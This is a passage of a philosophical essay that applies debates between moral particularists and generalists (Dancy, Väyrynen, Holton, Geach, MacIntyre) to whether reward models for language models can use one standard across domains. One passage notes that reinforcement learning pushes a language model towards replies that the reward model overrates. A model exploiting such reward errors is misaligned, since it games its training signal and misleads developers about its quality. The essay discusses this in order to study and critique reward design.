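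He compares this knowledge to knowing the word "and". The word usually joins two statements, but it does something else in "two and two make four", in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child found downstairs at midnight. Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make. They can cope with uses they haven't met before, and they don't work out the unusual ones by comparing them to a central meaning.

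McDowell adds an argument about teaching. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and explains a little of why, and the pupil then manages new ones. Supposing that the pupil has picked up a hidden formula doesn't make this less remarkable, because we would then have to explain how the pupil guessed the right formula from so little. He prefers to say that instruction sharpens the pupil's sense of which situations are alike.

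Other particularists describe moral knowledge as trained perception or as a skill, like riding a bicycle. These comparisons suggest that experts don't consult principles, but they don't show that principles are absent. A fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, adds that talk of perception can lead holists back to a kind of atomism, in which each moral observation depends neither on other observations nor on judgement. Tuck's objection, the most damaging for transfer, is that comparison with earlier cases cannot explain how people judged the first cases, or how they judge a situation entirely unlike any before it.

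The philosopher Gilbert Harman approached the issue in 2005 through statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can predict new cases from a sample. Most learning methods use old cases to form a general rule, then apply it to whatever comes next. Transduction skips the rule and goes directly from the old cases to the particular new ones that need an answer.

For example, suppose a learner places messages on a scale from 0 to 10 by how upset the writer seems, and knows that a joke was welcome at 1 and unwelcome at 9. An ordinary learner might draw a line halfway, at 5, and use it for all later messages. A transductive learner waits for the batch it has to judge, say messages at 2, 3, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. The widest gap among the old and new messages is between 6 and 8.5, so it divides them there. It therefore judges that a joke would be welcome at 6, while the ordinary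 learner judges that it would be unwelcome. The transductive learner doesn't judge any message outside the batch. "Divide at the widest gap" is also a rule, but it is about how to learn rather than when jokes are welcome.

Whether the gap is a better guide than the halfway line depends on whether messages in a cluster deserve the same treatment. Harman argued that transduction can be more effective than methods that generalise first, so a person could reasonably judge a new moral case without first accepting a general principle. He left open whether people learn this way, which he thought was a difficult empirical question.

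This supports particularism as a possibility, but it doesn't describe an ordinary reward model. Training fixes the function r(x,y) before a new prompt arrives, and the model applies it to every prompt and response. Harman counted even tacit principles that nobody could put into words, and in that broad sense the model relies on a general principle, though not in the narrower sense of a standard that people could state and use.

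### Berker's objection

Selim Berker argues that particularists have made reasons so variable that they can no longer explain what a reason is. On his account of their view, plain facts about an act, such as that it would amuse someone, determine the reasons for and against it, and those reasons together determine whether it is right. Holism makes the step from facts to reasons depend on context. Berker also attributes to particularists the claim that no finite formula states how reasons combine to give a verdict, which he calls noncombinatorialism.

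He compares this to a strange version of Newtonian physics. In ordinary Newtonian physics, the gravitational force between two particles depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the separate forces. In the particularist version, moving a third particle can cancel or reverse the force between the other two, and no formula gives the combined effect.

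The problem arises when both kinds of variation occur together. Suppose an engineer labels a signal inside a reward model "reason for". The label would have some meaning if jokes always triggered the signal, or if the signal always raised the score. But if different features trigger it on different occasions, and no statable pattern connects it to the score, the word "for" seems to mean nothing. Berker argues that the notion of a reason needs some constancy, either in which features provide reasons or in how reasons affect the verdict. If particularists supply it by accepting a formula for combining reasons, he thinks they commit themselves to many exceptionless principles.

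Andrea Lechler discussed the objection critically in a 2012 article, *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?* The dispute is partly about how much particularists have to claim. In the summary Berker quotes, Dancy says only that reasons don't necessarily combine by simple addition. Berker infers a stronger claim from other remarks, including one that it is "variability all the way down".

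Particularists could also accept a weak regularity: if everything else stays the same, strengthening a reason in favour of a reply never makes the reply worse overall. This gives "in favour" a meaning without supplying a formula, because indefinitely many ways of combining reasons satisfy it. A strict particularist may dislike any general claim without exceptions, but this one doesn't specify which features are reasons. The objection therefore seems to call for particularists to concede something, but not to give up their view. Berker suggests that they might do better to abandon the picture of reasons and weights. McDowell's account, which uses silencing and salience, already relies on that picture much less than Dancy's does.

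### Whether people without principles are trustworthy

Hooker thinks particularism would be dangerous as well as mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main worry is about predictability. People gain enormously from cooperation, which requires them to know roughly what others will do. Someone who lends money wants to know that the borrower regards a promise as binding, and may not be reassured if the borrower plans to decide whether to repay only when payment is due.

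Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable to one another. That is true of close friends, but according to the encyclopedia, someone who judges every case on its merits is plausibly less predictable than someone with principles. It also cites research from other fields, much of which found that rules did better than expert judgement. But the more exceptions and judgement generalists build into their principles, the less predictable those principles make people.

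Another worry is special pleading, where people persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. Generalists say that a principle adopted in advance makes this harder. Dancy's remedy is to look again as hard as one can at the reasons in the case. He admits that this isn't infallible, but says that appealing to principle isn't either.

The worry about trust is more serious for reward models than for people. Dancy's reply works best where people share enough of an outlook to anticipate each other's judgements, and a developer can't assume this of a network. Looking harder at a case also can't correct a mistake when the judge is a fixed function. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards replies the reward model overrates, so an error that would be rare in ordinary use can become common. People can at least check a written rule.

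Particularists can accept rules as warning signs. *Particularism and Generalism Revisited* (Thériault, 2020) quotes the particularist Margaret Little as saying that the enemy is "not generalization, but codification". A developer could use "don't open a condolence with a joke" in this way without treating it as part of what makes condolences good.

### What particularism recommends for reward models

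If particularists are right, a reward model needs to learn from many different cases, including some in which a familiar feature has an unfamiliar effect. It would learn less from ten thousand more examples of welcome jokes than from a few hundred in which the joke wasn't funny or caused pain. It also needs the context that determines a feature's effect, such as the earlier conversation and what the user is trying to achieve. No fixed list of criteria would be enough, however long, though a list could still help annotators notice relevant features.

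Particularists expect exceptions within a domain as well as across domains, so their view does not imply that each domain should have its own reward model. A condolence model that always counted humour against a reply would rely on fixed rules as much as a universal model, only over a smaller area. If a woman writes that her father was a comedian and that she can't bear any more solemn messages, a funny story about him may be the kindest reply.

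Dividing the data can also deprive each model of useful comparisons. If the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference were split evenly among ten domains, each model would have about 4,000. The condolence model might be trained without the banter that would help it recognise an affectionate joke. Dancy thinks that other cases can inform a judgement without dictating it, which is a reason to train one model on all of them, though what it learns from banter may still be wrong for grief.

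## The view that principles can allow reasons to vary

Holistic generalists accept Dancy's holism but think a principle can include the conditions that determine whether a consideration counts for or against an action. If they are right, people might be able to write one standard under which a joke improves a reply about a cat but spoils a reply about a death.

### Principles that include their own conditions

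The philosopher Richard Holton, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*, gives the example of a compost heap whose worms do best at a certain level of acidity. Adding something strongly alkaline helps the worms if the heap is too acidic and harms them if it is already alkaline. Composting is therefore holistic in Dancy's sense, but it still has principles. Once people know what the worms need, they can work out the effect of an addition from its acidity and volume and the state of the heap.

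According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge find the same structure in Kant. One version of Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. On McKeever and Ridge's reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative. Otherwise it counts for nothing. Happiness is therefore a variable reason, and one principle determines when it counts.

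Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, sorts all possible cases by whether any given feature is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or neither. The feature behaves holistically if the cases fall into more than one group. An exceptionless generalisation can still describe where the boundaries between the groups lie, and it may be quite simple.

An atomist could rewrite many principles of this kind by making the conditions part of the reason. Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, compares two principles about promises. On the first, a promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless it was given under deception or duress. On the second, an uncoerced and informed promise is always a reason to do what one promised. The two principles agree about every case, even if they explain the cases differently. Two reward models that followed them would give identical scores, so an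 engineer would have grounds to prefer one only if it were easier to learn or check.

Dancy admits that he has sometimes been "rash enough to claim" that holism makes moral principles impossible. Schroeder thinks the real target of Dancy's argument is the stronger view that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Ross held a view like this about prima facie duties. But a theory can be completely general without assuming this view. For example, some believers in divine commands hold the exceptionless principle that every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it, but they don't think any act is wrong in itself, even disobeying God.

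### Whether such principles would be accidents

Dancy replies that holism may be compatible with principles, but it gives us no reason to expect them. He says it would be "a sort of cosmic accident" if one set of principles captured every moral reason.

McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. Suppose being good just is being a pleasure that isn't malicious. Then it would be no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. The compost principles aren't accidental either, because the worms' needs explain them.

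In *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) tries to show that something similar is true of moral reasons in general. He thinks that whenever a fact is a moral reason, something explains why it is one, which he calls the reason's basis. For example, promises might be reasons because keeping them sustains a practice that benefits people. Keeping a promise extracted by manipulation would help the manipulator exploit the practice, so the basis is missing and the promise gives no reason. The same basis explains why promises usually count and why some don't. Similarly, a joke about the cat might be welcome because it shares in the owner's delight, and a joke about the dead father fails because there is no delight to share.

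Dancy accepts that every moral truth has an explanation, but he calls these explanations "stubbornly particular". So the dispute is about whether explaining one case commits a person to anything about other cases. Väyrynen thinks it does. Someone who says that a promise matters because keeping it sustains a useful practice has to accept that other promises matter when keeping them would do the same. Väyrynen acknowledges that he can't prove every moral reason has a basis of this kind. His argument shows how principles could allow reasons to vary, but it doesn't establish what those principles are.

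### Four ways to qualify a principle

The principle that a false statement counts against a reply is sensible but has obvious exceptions. For example, someone preparing for a game of two truths and a lie may ask for a believable lie about themselves. Hooker lists such exceptions, and allows that lying may not count against an act when people have agreed to try to deceive one another. Väyrynen objects that the list might be too long to state, and that a list doesn't explain why its items belong on it. Other philosophers have proposed principles that don't need a list.

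| Proposal | Principle about false statements | Why the party game is an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McKeever and Ridge's default principle | A false statement counts against a reply unless something else in the situation explains why it doesn't | The rules of the game explain why it doesn't |
| Väyrynen's hedged principle | A false statement counts against a reply when it has whatever relation makes falsehoods bad, such as betraying someone's trust | The players have agreed to be fooled, so the lie betrays nobody's trust |
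| Holton's "that's it" principle | If a reply contains a false statement, and that's it, the reply is bad | "That's it" is untrue, because a more specific principle about games applies |
| Mark Lance and Margaret Little's defeasible generalisation | In privileged conditions, a false statement counts against a reply | A bluffing game is not a privileged condition |

Default principles are easy to state but leave open what could defeat them. Someone who knows that falsehoods count against a response unless something explains why they don't must still recognise that explanation. Väyrynen's hedged principles are more informative because they identify what is bad about falsehoods, such as the betrayal of trust. Applying one still takes judgement, since a person has to understand what betraying trust involves and notice when it happens. Väyrynen also denies that generalism requires anyone to be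 able to state a principle's conditions in non-moral terms, so his version could be true even if the standard could not be codified.

Hedged principles face a difficulty when a feature matters for different reasons in different cases. Väyrynen's example is killing, which might be wrong because it frustrates the victim's interests, destroys something of intrinsic value, or violates the victim's dignity. He replies that there could be a separate principle for each basis, or that one basis always makes killing wrong and the others make it worse. Which reply is right affects what a reward model could transfer between domains. If false statements are bad in medical answers because they endanger patients, and in history lessons because they leave students with false beliefs, a model that learned to penalize only dangerous falsehoods could miss a harmless-looking error, such as a wrong date for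 a battle.

In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Yet the argument "this is a killing, killing is wrong, so this is wrong" seems to fail when we learn that the killing was in self-defence. Holton solves this problem by adding the premise "that's it", which means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the principles in the argument. Learning about the self-defence then shows that this premise is false, but the argument remains valid.

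Holton discusses a problem that the "that's it" clause creates. Take the absurd principle "if a reply contains a false statement, and that's it, the reply is good". To refute it, we need a bad reply that contains a false statement and for which "that's it" holds. But a defender can always produce a more specific principle by adding an irrelevant truth, such as "if a reply contains a false statement, and grass is green, and that's it, the reply is bad". This supersedes the absurd principle, so its "that's it" clause never holds and no case can refute the principle. Holton responds by denying that statements padded with unnecessary clauses are moral principles, though he leaves the details open.

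Holton calls his view "principled particularism". He thinks every true moral verdict follows from some true principle, but no finite set of principles yields all the true verdicts. A developer who accepted this could cite a principle to justify any particular score but could never write a complete rubric.

Lance and Little compare moral generalisations to statements such as "tigers have stripes", which are true even though some tigers lack them. Such statements need not describe most cases. The encyclopedia credits Ravi Thakral with the observation that "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" allows far more exceptions than "mosquitoes have wings". Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, similarly argues that if default reasons rest on what is normal, "normal" can't mean a definite proportion of cases. This matters for reward models because ordinary preference training rewards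 agreement with the majority of its examples. If most prompts in a dataset came from people writing fiction, a model could learn that false statements are usually harmless, even though truthfulness is the sensible default when someone asks a question.

### How one default defeats another

The philosopher John Horty has worked out in detail how defaults interact. In his system, a default is a rule that supports a conclusion unless something interferes. It is triggered when its premise is true. If two triggered defaults support conflicting conclusions, the one with higher priority defeats the other. Suppose a judge of replies uses two defaults:

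- If the writer is being playful, a joke is appropriate.
- If the writer mentions a recent death, a joke is inappropriate.

The second has higher priority. The post about the cat triggers only the first, so a joke is appropriate. If a writer makes fun of hospital food and then mentions that their father died on Tuesday, the message triggers both, and the second overrides the first.

Defeat of this sort resembles outweighing, but Horty's system can also represent a reason that disappears altogether. Some defaults remove other defaults from consideration. Three defaults are enough for Dancy's example of the drug that swaps red and blue:

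- If the thing looks red, conclude that it is red.
- If it looks red and you have taken the drug, conclude that it is blue.
- If you have taken the drug, disregard the first default.

Without the drug, only the first default is triggered, and the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is red. After the drug, the third default removes the first, so the appearance is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, and the second default supports the conclusion that it is blue. The three defaults themselves have not changed. Priorities among defaults needn't be fixed in advance either, since further defaults can determine them.

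Schroeder compares Horty's approach with Ross's. For Ross, whether an act is wrong overall varies with context because it depends on the combined effect of all the prima facie duties that apply. For Horty, whether something is a reason varies with context because it depends on the combined effect of all the defaults. *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) also tries to explain holism with a few simple principles. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that holism is true "but uninterestingly so", because he thinks principles govern a weaker relation, being "normatively connected", which a fact can have to an act without being a reason for it.

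A particularist can reply that someone has to supply the defaults and that the list may never be complete. Horty's system shows only that reasons could vary in a principled way.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents an artificial agent that learns defaults of this kind. In a simulation, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in and will drown without help. The agent may start without a default about drowning people. If it then carries on with its delivery, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a default linking a person in the water to an obligation to rescue them. It can learn in the same way which default has priority when it can't both attempt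 the rescue and avoid pushing someone off the bridge.

Separate modules then make the agent act on its obligations. A safety filter can block moves that would push someone off the bridge, while a network trained by reinforcement learning can carry out rescues. In the first experiments, the agent learned to reason from the judge's feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred. Dargasz argues that what it has learned applies to any situation with the same morally relevant facts, though the agent still has to recognise those facts.

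The judge in these experiments was a rule-based program, so the results show that an agent can learn rules from feedback on cases when rules produced that feedback. They do not show that feedback from people would yield a stable set of rules. The judge also identified the reason the agent had missed, whereas preference labels record only a verdict and so give a reward model much less information.

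### The argument from learning

Some generalists argue that people could not have learned to make moral judgements unless those judgements followed a pattern. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend this view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how descriptive information changes a verdict. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and judge it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again.

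People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had nothing in common except being right, people couldn't use the examples to judge the next act. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the descriptive facts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports their related objection to the claim that moral concepts are shapeless. They say this claim conflicts with a platitude, roughly that whether a word applies to something depends on what the thing is like. Tsu gives the shapeless version of particularism a limited defence.

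Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there is a pattern people can follow, not that they can state it as a principle. Holton also questions whether learning requires a finite set of principles. Kurt Gödel proved that no such set yields all the truths of elementary arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet people learn arithmetic. Holton acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A finite set of rules does cover the sums that children learn to do reliably, and Gödel's result gives no reason to think people can recognise all the truths those rules leave out.

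McKeever and Ridge offer a different argument. People often reach justified moral conclusions from limited information, which McKeever and Ridge think would be impossible unless true default principles connected the facts people have with the conclusions they draw. Schroeder finds this suspicious. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans may likewise be justified in concluding that all swans are white, but it is far from clear that this requires a true principle of the form "if you have seen a hundred white swans, then, other things equal, all swans are white".

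The second stage of their argument concerns practical wisdom, the ability to make sound moral judgements across a wide range of new situations. McKeever and Ridge think the best explanation is that a wise person already knows every kind of fact that can be a reason, an enabler or a defeater, and how they interact. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, calls this the checklist model. Its supposed advantage is that a finite list of facts to look for would explain how a wise person can judge even very unfamiliar situations. McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a wise person visiting a completely alien culture. They say she could work out which of its practices were right if she knew all the non-moral facts about it. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, they note that a finite and manageable number of possible reasons would make it much more plausible that someone could codify morality.

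Leibowitz replies that skills also extend to new situations. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can handle unfamiliar ground if it resembles what she knows, and would probably learn faster than a novice on ground that doesn't. He imagines Wendy, whose moral judgements are as reliable as Wanda's at home and in similar places, but who can't make any in a radically alien world. It isn't obvious that Wendy lacks practical wisdom, so a theory may need to explain only her abilities.

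Schroeder also objects that the checklist makes moral knowledge all or nothing. People whose list lacked an item could not be sure they had checked everything relevant, and so could not gain knowledge in the way the model describes. This makes it hard to see how children gradually acquire moral knowledge. He adds that McKeever and Ridge don't require a short list for ordinary beliefs. They allow that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, and that almost anything can undermine that evidence, yet people still know things.

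Reward models so far resemble Wendy more than Wanda, since many of them judge poorly when the domain or format changes. The argument from practical wisdom starts from an ability to judge well almost anywhere, and it is doubtful that reward models have this ability. If a model did have it, there would be something for generalists to explain, but Leibowitz's reply would still apply, because a network might have a wide-ranging skill without containing a checklist.

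### Whether a trained reward model is a principle

A trained reward model assigns a score to every response it can read. In this it resembles the complete mapping from non-moral facts to moral verdicts, known as a supervenience function, which neither side counts as a principle. As Leibowitz points out, nobody explains why an act is right by saying that any act in a world exactly like this one would be right. A developer therefore has little reason to think that the network itself is the principle generalists are looking for.

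A network is more than a list of this kind. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, and a reward model with eight billion parameters has far too few to store a separate verdict for each. It must therefore treat many prompts alike based on what they share, and in this respect it is closer to a principle than the full mapping is.

Whether a network is close enough to a principle depends on what a principle has to do. Holton defines particularism as the view that no finite set of finite principles yields all the correct verdicts. A network is a finite recipe for verdicts, so if a recipe counts as a principle, a perfect network would seem to refute particularism about responses on that definition. But Holton adds that particularists' worries would remain even if the cases were merely too numerous to survey. Väyrynen's requirements are stricter: a principle must be something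 people can think about and dispute, and it should mention only features relevant enough to help explain the verdict. A network takes in every word of a response, relevant or not. It might score a set of condolences correctly because the bad ones all contained exclamation marks. The punctuation would not explain why those messages were bad, and the network could give a cruel message without exclamation marks a high score.

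If researchers found that a network's scores for jokes depended on the writer's mood and the joke's target, their description of that dependence could be a principle. A principle can therefore describe a network even if nobody wrote it into the network.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used this possibility against Dancy, who had suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. Guarini trained simple recurrent networks, which process a description one element at a time and store their previous internal state as a kind of memory. Each description presented a moral case, such as one person killing another or letting them die, with a motive or a consequence. The training cases came with verdicts but no explicit rules, and the trained networks produced plausible verdicts on many new cases.

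Guarini accepts that some classification is possible without consulting principles, but he argues that this doesn't establish Dancy's view, because a standard may still fit what a network has learned without being given rules. He is interested in "surveyable" standards, which are short and simple enough for a person to take in. The statement that killing counts against an act could be one, if it describes a way in which the network treats cases as similar. Guarini also argues that Dancy's view has trouble explaining why some analogies are closer than others, because comparing cases involves several dimensions of similarity and contributory standards try to say what those dimensions are. He thinks principles are especially useful for explaining how people revise a verdict on one case after comparing that case with another.

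Guarini's networks are a favourable setting for this argument because the descriptions already divided each case into a few elements, such as the act and the motive. The researcher had therefore largely decided what could be relevant. A reward model receives a whole conversation, and the writer may only hint at the important fact. Guarini's results do undermine the inference that no rules describe a network if nobody gave it any. But they don't show that a standard short enough for a person to survey would describe a model trained on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations.

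## The view that each kind of task has its own standard

A short standard that covers every conversation may be hard to find because none exists. The domain-relative view holds that proofs, condolences and diagnoses each have their own standard, which the separate functions r_d represent. On this view, nobody can say whether a response is good without specifying what kind of response it is. The best-known argument for this view starts from the grammar of the word "good".

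### Good knives and good poems

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach divides adjectives into two groups. "Red" is predicative, because a red book is a book and is also red. "Big" is attributive, because its meaning depends on the noun. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal, because it is big only for a flea.

Geach argues that "good" is always attributive. One person might see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together they would know it was a red car. They could not learn that it was a good car by combining separate reports that it was good and that it was a car. Geach concludes that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". A good knife is sharp and comfortable to hold, but a good poem has neither quality, and the two need not share any other property that makes them good.

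Judith Jarvis Thomson develops the argument in *Normativity* (2008). The forum post *On Goodness and Normativity (Judith Jarvis Thomson)* quotes a passage in which she rejects the idea that good people, good tennis players and good toasters share a property of goodness. Her test is whether an adjective still applies when we describe the same thing as a member of another kind. A red car that is also a birthday present is a red birthday present, but a good tennis player who is also a pianist may be a terrible pianist. Lenman (2018) writes in *Thomson on goodness* that Thomson thinks nothing is simply good, only good in some way, such as good at football or baking.

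If Geach and Thomson are right, moral theories like Moore's face a problem. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, explain that consequentialists judge acts by how good the results are, so they need a sense of "good" that doesn't depend on a noun. Some critics answer that we plainly have such a sense. For example, someone can think a nuclear missile that works perfectly is bad without thinking it is a bad missile.

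A persuasive scam email raises the same problem for responses. It is good as a scam email, but most people would call it a bad response to a request for one. Geach can explain this without a general property of goodness, because one thing can belong to several kinds. He says that a tennis stroke is also a human act, and that a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act. Similarly, writing a good scam email can be a bad act of assistance.

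Geach denies that "good" is therefore ambiguous, and compares it to "square of". We square 2 by multiplying it by 2, and 3 by multiplying it by 3. The multiplier changes with the number, but "square of" has one meaning, and each number has one square. Similarly, he thinks the kind of thing something is determines what makes it good.

This comparison leaves room for transfer. Someone who has learned how to square numbers can square one they have never seen. If a good member of a kind is one that serves the kind's purpose well, a reward model that had learned the purpose of condolences from ordinary text might judge them well without any condolences in its preference data. Geach says that people who don't know what hygrometers are for don't really know what the word means. But the purpose of a poem is much harder to state than that of a hygrometer, which is to measure humidity.

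### Whether "response" names a kind

Some nouns, such as Geach's examples "thing" and "event", set almost no standard for what would make something good. Geach says it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, but that it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind itself sets the standard for being a good one, as is true of toasters but not pebbles.

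The word "response", like "event" and unlike "toaster", implies little about what makes something a good one. The same hundred words about prime numbers could be a good proof and a poor explanation for a ten-year-old. A response does have to respond to something, so a paragraph about tyres is a bad response to a question about ibuprofen. But this requirement rarely helps an annotator choose between two relevant replies.

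Annotators therefore have to supply a more specific noun themselves. Suppose someone posts a poem about their late mother and asks what people think. An annotator looking for a good critique prefers the reply that points out a weak third verse, while one looking for a good condolence prefers the reply that doesn't mention it. Their preference labels would conflict even if they agreed completely about what makes a good critique and what makes a good condolence. A reward model trained on those labels would have no direct sign that the annotators had judged different kinds of thing.

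### Standards that belong to practices

Alasdair MacIntyre gives an account of where many of these standards come from in *After Virtue*, from which he excerpted *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981). He describes a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, which partly define the activity. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods internal to the practice. His examples include chess, farming, architecture, physics and painting.

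The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains internal goods with MacIntyre's example of a child who learns chess in return for sweets. At first the child has a reason to win but no reason not to cheat. Later the child may come to enjoy the skills that chess develops, and cheating would then defeat the purpose of playing. The sweets are an external good, which the child could get in many other ways, while the internal goods come only from playing chess.

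Popularity is an external good for a proof. Readers who can't follow the mathematics may prefer a smoothly written proof with a hidden error to a correct but awkward one. A reward model trained on their preferences would learn what pleases them instead of what mathematicians count as a good proof. MacIntyre says that newcomers have to accept a practice's existing standards because they don't yet know enough to judge their own work. That is a reason to recruit annotators with relevant degrees, as Wang and colleagues did, or to have professionals write the rubrics.

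MacIntyre argues that every practice needs honesty, courage and justice, since participants have to judge one another's work truthfully and fairly. But these are virtues of the participants, and don't translate directly into features of what they make. For example, a novel can be full of falsehoods even though novelists should be honest with one another about their drafts.

### Roles in place of preferences

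MacIntyre finds an older kind of relative standard in Homer, for whom a virtue is a quality that enables people to do what their social role requires. We have to know what a warrior king should do before we can say what his virtues are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that developers should align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

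Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this view as an alternative to treating human preferences as the target. One of their arguments relies on Geach's distinction. Annotators comparing responses are usually asked something like how well each one follows the instructions. Their answers are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", not of what is good overall or even good for the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer that reward models trained on these judgements can guide behaviour in the context where the judgements were made but are unlikely to generalise beyond it.

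Another argument is based on the fact that a reward model scores every option on one scale. People can rank options this way only if they are willing to trade their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often are willing when they buy groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework. In harder choices, such as between two careers, a person may think neither option is better without thinking they are exactly equal.

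Preferences also change, and not always because people have learned something. People in oppressive or addictive surroundings may come to want what those surroundings offer. Combining many people's preferences adds problems. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories, but the law and the writers' interests matter too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They conclude that preferences are evidence about the right standard and should not be the standard itself.

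Most of these arguments count against using preferences as the target, but they don't show that there are many standards. A utilitarian could accept that people sometimes want what is bad for them and still propose human welfare as the one standard for every domain. Only the argument about goodness-of-a-kind directly supports separate standards, and its prediction about reward models depends on how much those standards overlap. A model that has learned to recognise when a reply ignores an instruction could still be useful in an unfamiliar domain, because people give instructions in nearly every domain.

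### Where one domain ends and another begins

Anyone who holds that each domain has its own standard needs a way to tell domains apart. "Medical advice" covers a question about ibuprofen, a cancer diagnosis and a leaflet for schoolchildren, and a good answer to one would be a strange answer to another. We could split the domain by topic, then by reader, then by the reader's state of mind. Eventually each prompt would be its own domain, and judging a response to one prompt would not help us judge a response to another.

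MacIntyre's examples suggest where to stop dividing tasks into kinds with their own standards. He counts architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. By analogy, naming a variable would not have its own standard, because what makes a name good depends on the wider work of writing software. This would keep domains fairly broad. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that MacIntyre is vague about what counts as a practice, and it isn't clear whether his definition covers condolence or banter about cats.

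MacIntyre and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also disagree about who should set the standard. In MacIntyre's account, experienced practitioners maintain and revise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include everyone with a relevant stake, and they suggest that developers might favour annotators whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Doctors, for example, might admire a precise explanation of a diagnosis even if patients can't follow it. But somebody has to decide which domain a task belongs to before a developer can assemble the right group. If jokes about illness belong to medicine, doctors and patients should help set the standard, and if they belong to comedy, perhaps comedians should.

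In practice, the people who build a dataset draw the boundaries between kinds of task, often for convenience. HelpSteer3-Preference separates prompts in languages other than English from general, scientific and coding prompts. A request for help with a condolence letter therefore falls into one category in English and another in French, though the letter has the same purpose in both.

Requests that belong to two domains are harder still. Suppose a man asks for a funny explanation of his gout diagnosis. The funniest reply exaggerates the danger of eating a single prawn, and the most accurate one is dull. The first is better by the standard for comedy and the second by the standard for medical explanation, but neither standard includes a rule for weighing it against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention systems that change their standard when a user selects a "mode", but this man would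 need two modes at once.

The wording of the request is some help. He asked for "a funny explanation", where "funny" describes the manner of the explanation, so the reply should leave him with true beliefs about gout. The exaggerated prawn would be fine if he had asked for a comedy sketch about gout. But the wording wouldn't be enough if the diagnosis were a cancer he had learned about that morning. A good reply would then depend on why he wanted to laugh, which is a question about him rather than about explanations or comedy.

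### "Assistant" as a single role

Generalists can answer that whoever writes the proof, the condolence and the joke about gout is acting as an assistant in each case, and that a good assistant writes each one in the way that helps the person who asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They want narrow systems to follow standards specific to their tasks, but propose "the normative ideal of a good assistant" for general-purpose ones.

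In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume that a person's preferences in one context apply in another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps people make them without pretending to know the best option. It respects the person's deeper values as well as the immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help with a direct harm. This ideal explains why a persuasive scam email is a bad response. It also suggests that an assistant who wasn't sure what the man with cancer wanted could ask him.

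The ideal of a good assistant is much less useful for judging proofs. A good assistant provides a good proof when someone needs one, but knowing this doesn't help anyone tell a valid step from an invalid one. The single standard for assistants therefore seems to be partly a way to choose which other standards apply and to settle conflicts between them. Even "assistant" may be too broad a category for one standard, because a tutor should sometimes withhold an answer that a reference tool should give at once.

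Michael Ridge, who defended default principles with Sean McKeever, offers a different kind of unity in his book *Impassioned Belief* (2014). He accepts Geach's point that "good" is incomplete by itself, but thinks it has the same meaning everywhere. To call something good is to say that any standard of a certain kind would rank it highly, and the context determines which kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the standard may be moral in one conversation, a matter of etiquette in another and strategic in a game of chess. Ridge extends the idea to other words, according to Alwood's (2014) review of the book. Something "ought" to be done if the standards recommend it and "must" be done if they require it, and a consideration is a "reason" to do it if they give that consideration positive weight.

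The reading-group post *chapter 1 locating normative thought* (2014) objects that Ridge leaves too much for context to do. The word "I" also depends on context, but it follows the simple rule of referring to the speaker, and there is no such rule for which standard "good" refers to. If a chess player secretly decides to lose, an onlooker may call a move bad while the player calls it good, and they will talk past each other. A commenter replies that "nearby" also depends on context without such a simple rule, yet nobody concludes that it is ambiguous.

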